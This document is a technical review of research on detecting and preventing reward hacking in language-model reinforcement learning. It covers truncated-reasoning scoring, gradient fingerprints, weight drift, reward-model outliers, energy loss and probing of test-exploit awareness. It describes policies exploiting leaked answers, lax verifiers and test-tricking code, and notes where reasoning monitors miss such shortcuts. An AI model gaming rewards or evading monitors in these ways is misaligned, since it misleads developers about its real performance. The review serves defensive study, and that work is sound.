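Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that a shortcut takes less work than the task. A policy that uses one should therefore be able to earn the reward before it has finished, or even begun, its reasoning. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), measures this in five steps.

1. Sample an answer together with its reasoning.
2. Cut the reasoning at successive points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
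3. After each cut, insert a marker that ends the reasoning, so that the policy has to answer at once.
4. Score the forced answers with the training reward. In mathematics, the team sampled five answers per cut and averaged their rewards.
5. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.

Here are two invented answers, both of which earn the full reward in the end:

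| | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early success | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Late success | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a first area of 0.25 × (0.3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.95 and a second area of 0.25 × (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.28. The threshold is the policy's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning. If the threshold were 0.40, TRACE would flag the first answer and pass the second.

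### TRACE against a monitor that reads the reasoning

The team planted flaws in two kinds of task and trained policies until they earned more reward than policies trained without the flaws.

| Task | Flaw in the prompt | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Big-Math) | correct answer disguised as a problem number | any negative number passes |
| Programming (APPS) | solution included, with an instruction not to use it | any program containing "else" passes |

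When the answer had been leaked, exploits were identified by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the policy still solved the problem. When the reward was flawed, they were identified by rescoring the policy's answers with a sound verifier.

TRACE was compared with a monitor, a language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it looks like hacking (Qwen2.5-72B for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B for code). For a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE held at 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter of the prompts leaked the answer. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed in much the same way in hacked and clean runs, so neither would have revealed the hacking.

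The comparison favours TRACE because the monitors are 2024 models, and a stronger one might do better. TRACE also uses the actual reward function, including its flaw, whereas the monitors have only the text. When the leaked answer had to be calculated, for example when it was given as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the policy had to write out the calculation, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect the shortcut. TRACE is therefore most useful when the shortcut requires no written working.

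Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used TRACE to look for an unknown flaw. They split answers into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the clusters. The model identified the leaked problem numbers, but their prompt weakens this evidence because it had already mentioned that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question.

### False alarms on easy questions

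A policy can get a high TRACE score without reward hacking if a question is easy enough to answer without reasoning. For example, if it can answer 17 + 5 immediately, it earns the reward at every cut and the area is 1.0. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem because a policy can guess from the options. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that policies trained on such questions relied less on their written reasoning.

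Overlong reasoning also raises the score. Suppose an honest policy finds the answer in 400 tokens and spends another 1,200 rechecking it. It can answer correctly from the 25% cut onwards, so its score is at least 0.75. The extra text may well be length inflation, but flagging it as a shortcut would be a false positive. The team proposes measuring how much training has raised the score on clean questions and adjusting the threshold accordingly. They also suggest using a percentile as the threshold, which makes sense because many honest answers score above the average.

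TRACE can also miss exploits. If the reward counts the tokens in the reasoning, a truncated answer earns less than a complete one, so the curve for pure padding rises late, as it does for honest work. TRACE also needs some reasoning to truncate, and the team had to leave one small policy in the programming experiments out of the comparison because it stopped writing any. Sentinel outputs usually lack reasoning to truncate too.

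### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look at how the policy's parameters would have to change to make an answer more likely. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, including its reasoning, they take the gradient of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)=-\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

GRPO uses the same kind of gradient, with the opposite sign, and weights it by the advantage. The detector leaves the advantage out, so any difference between two answers' gradients comes from the answers themselves and how the policy processes them. The method, called GRIFT, has five steps.

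1. It selects the five layers of the network that change the policy's internal representation most.
2. It adds small trainable matrices (LoRA adapters) to those layers and computes the gradient for them alone.
3. It multiplies this gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers, and scales the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts the fingerprints into two groups.
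5. An expert reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains the exploits. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 played the expert.

If $d_h$ and $d_c$ are a fingerprint's squared distances from the centres of the hacking and clean groups, its hacking score is

$$S=\frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_c}}.$$

For $d_h=0.4$ and $d_c=0.9$, this gives 0.62.

The team reused the leaked-answer tasks from the TRACE experiments and added AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions where a policy can guess the right option after faulty reasoning. On both AR-LSAT and code, GRIFT had an F1 of about 0.80 and TRACE about 0.60, while the monitor scored about 0.40 on AR-LSAT and 0.10 on code. In mathematics, GRIFT reached 0.75 at step 10, when TRACE and the monitor had not yet exceeded 0.53 and 0.43. GRIFT became less accurate once exploits made up more than 90% of the answers,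 because K-means tends to form groups of similar size.

Two details weaken these results. On AR-LSAT, the "true" labels came from GPT-5, which read the reasoning and judged its soundness. Reading the text evidently works there if the reader is good enough, so the older monitor's low score isn't evidence against monitors in general. In code, GPT-5.3 judged 94–100% of the inspected answers in the clean group to be honest, but a test with wrong hints put the honest share at only 55–59%. Although the expert always picked the right group, that group still contained many exploits.

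The number of characters, words or sentences did not distinguish hacked answers from honest ones in these tasks, so GRIFT was not just measuring length. For the same reason, the experiments are not evidence that it can detect padding.

### Filtering the training data

Wang, Pham and colleagues also used the fingerprints to repair a policy. They stopped reinforcement learning before the exploit became dominant, sampled new responses from that checkpoint and kept those with correct final answers. They removed suspected exploits and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the real task, which for mathematics and code means accuracy without leaked answers.

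| Training | Mathematics | Code | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continues | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random subset | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning, filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, filtered by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the flaw | 48.4% | 36.5% | not applicable |

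GRIFT did best in all three tasks, but the test sets were small. It beat TRACE by about nine of 440 problems in mathematics and seven of 230 on AR-LSAT, and either lead could be due to chance. The lead in code, about 21 of 271, is more convincing. In mathematics, most of the gain over continued training came from stopping early, because the checkpoint already scored 30.5% and further training would have reduced that to 5.7%.

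### Directional drift

A third approach ignores individual answers and examines the whole policy. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, measured whether training keeps changing the parameters in the same direction. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the starting weights $W_0$ from the weights at step $t$ and split the difference into simple components:

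$$W_t-W_0=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{\top}.$$

This is a singular value decomposition. The component with the largest $\sigma$ accounts for the largest part of the change, and its vector $u_1$ gives the main direction in which the matrix's output has moved. The drift measure is the cosine of the angle between $u_1$ at step 20 and $u_1$ at step 80. If $u_1$ is (1, 0) at step 20 and (0.8, 0.6) at step 80, the cosine is 0.8, and if it has turned further, to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine falls to 0.6.

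In a clean run on the leaked-answer mathematics task, the average across layers was about 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. In a run with the leaked answers, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the values for some layers fell below 0.1.

A drop of 0.2 is hard to interpret without a clean run to compare it with, and a developer who suspects a flaw in the reward rarely has one. The direction might also change for a good reason, such as the prompts moving from algebra to geometry. In the experiment with leaked answers, a comparison with step 80 also comes too late to prevent the exploit, because the proxy reward had levelled off near 0.9 by about step 50.

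Deng and colleagues use trusted directions to prevent reward hacking rather than detect it. They first train the policy briefly on clean, supervised examples and take the main directions of the resulting change in the policy. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
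|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The protection is striking for such a simple rule, but the evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and a preliminary workshop paper. Restricting the gradient to any small set of directions could delay an exploit, even if the directions didn't come from clean examples. A run restricted to five random directions would show whether the clean examples matter.

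### Outliers inside a reward model

The detectors described so far target reasoning tasks with a verifier. For chat, where answers grow long under a learned preference model, the closest match is a reward model called InfoRM. An ordinary reward model can use any feature of an answer to predict which answer people prefer. InfoRM compresses the answer into a short vector, and its training penalises information in that vector that doesn't help predict the preference.

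Answers from the starting policy form a cloud in this compressed space. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures how far a new answer $s$ lies from the cloud, using the cloud's mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This squared Mahalanobis distance accounts for the cloud's shape. Suppose two independent dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. An answer 2 units from the mean along the wide dimension has $D^2=4$, while an answer 0.8 units away along the narrow one has $D^2=16$, because the starting policy's answers hardly vary in that direction.

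If the cloud is roughly normal, a chi-squared test converts $D^2$ to the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out. In two dimensions this probability is $e^{-D^2/2}$, or 14% for the first answer and 0.03% for the second. The detector flags answers whose probability is below 1%, and the share it flags is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%, so only the rise above that level matters.

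The early-stopping result for Llama2-7B used this detector. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, MOP stayed low early in training with an ordinary reward model, then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the trained policies fell late in the same runs. MOP was also measured on answers from policies trained on other reward models, so InfoRM can monitor a run without supplying its reward.

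GPT-4 also marked individual answers as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, verbose or repetitive. These answers were mostly outliers. The published curves combine all the faults, so they don't show how well MOP detects verbosity alone. A padded answer that otherwise resembles the starting policy's might not be an outlier.

The detector depends on the bottleneck, since outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. *InfoRM* (2024), the earlier version of the work, reported the same limit for a simpler measure, the Cluster Separation Index. This index groups the trained policy's answers into clusters and adds up the distances from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting policy, weighted by cluster size.

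An outlier can also be a good answer. Reinforcement learning can teach a style that the starting policy never used, such as the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and a detector that flags answers far from the old ones might flag answers in the new style.

### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a related signal inside the policy. Each layer of a language model receives a list of numbers for each token and outputs a new list. The "energy" of a list is the sum of its absolute values, and a layer's energy loss is its input energy minus its output energy, averaged over the answer's tokens. If the last layer receives (3, −4, 2) for one token and outputs (1, −2, 0.5), that token's loss is 9 − 3.5 = 5.5.

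Energy loss in the last layer rose during PPO training in all four models tested, and it was especially high for answers that GPT-4 marked as hacked. The team also proved that, below a certain threshold, higher energy loss lowers an upper limit on how much an answer can depend on its prompt. The actual dependence doesn't have to fall with that limit, but in measurements on three models, answers did become less tied to their context as energy loss rose.

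Miao and colleagues then subtracted from the reward a penalty for any change in energy loss relative to the starting policy. Their comparison with PPO plus a length penalty is the most direct result on length from any of these detectors. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the energy-penalised Llama3-8B in 58% of comparisons and the length-penalised one in 16%. The length penalty made training steadier, but quality still fell late in the run. The team attributes this decline to other exploits, such as excessive caution, that limiting length doesn't stop.

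This shows that the energy penalty covers more than length, but it doesn't establish a threshold at which energy loss identifies a padded answer. A developer would also have to distinguish the normal rise in energy loss during training from an excessive one, which again requires a comparison with known good answers.

### Asking the policy about its own tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs that come before the exploit. They used GRPO to train coding models against a flawed test program that a solution could trick, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to everything. In the main run, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on sound tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

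At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the policy a finished solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might get past them. Two LLM judges scored the replies from 0 to 5. The scores rose before exploits became common, and checkpoints with high scores but few exploits tended to precede heavy exploitation.

The team also looked for the same abilities in the policy's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They subtracted the average activations for low-scoring replies from the average for high-scoring ones and used the difference as a direction to track. Removing these directions from the activations reduced hacking and left most of the policy's coding ability intact. Finding the direction requires high-scoring replies, so a developer needs a checkpoint that can already describe an exploit. The direct questions are a more practical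 early warning because they work without such a checkpoint.

### Which detector fits which exploit

None of these experiments tested sentinel outputs, and the two that included verbosity used PPO.

| Detector | Exploits tested | Tested under GRPO? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | leaked answers, flawed verifiers | yes, in a smaller check; the main runs used RLOO | the reward function and a policy that can continue cut reasoning |
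| Gradient fingerprints | leaked answers, guessing | yes, on AR-LSAT | the policy's weights and 32 inspected answers |
| Directional drift | leaked answers | algorithm not named | saved weights and a clean run for comparison |
| InfoRM outliers | verbose or repetitive text, mixed with other faults | no | preference pairs, a special reward model and the starting policy's answers |
| Energy loss | redundant text, mixed with other faults | no | the last layer's internal states, before and after training |
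| Questions and activation directions | programs that trick the tests | yes | saved checkpoints and an LLM judge; activations for the directions |

If a policy has collapsed to a fixed phrase, comparing answers across prompts is simpler than any of these methods and needs only the text. For length inflation, comparing quality at similar lengths is more direct than measuring distance in a hidden space. TRACE and gradient fingerprints are worth the extra work when a verifier accepts the answers, the reasoning reads well and the developer suspects that the prompts leak the solutions.

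Runs with a planted bias would allow a fairer test of the detectors on style and length, because a clean score already shows when the hacking began in those runs. Applying each detector to the saved checkpoints would show whether it gives a warning before the clean score falls. Repeating this on runs without the bias would give its false-alarm rate.
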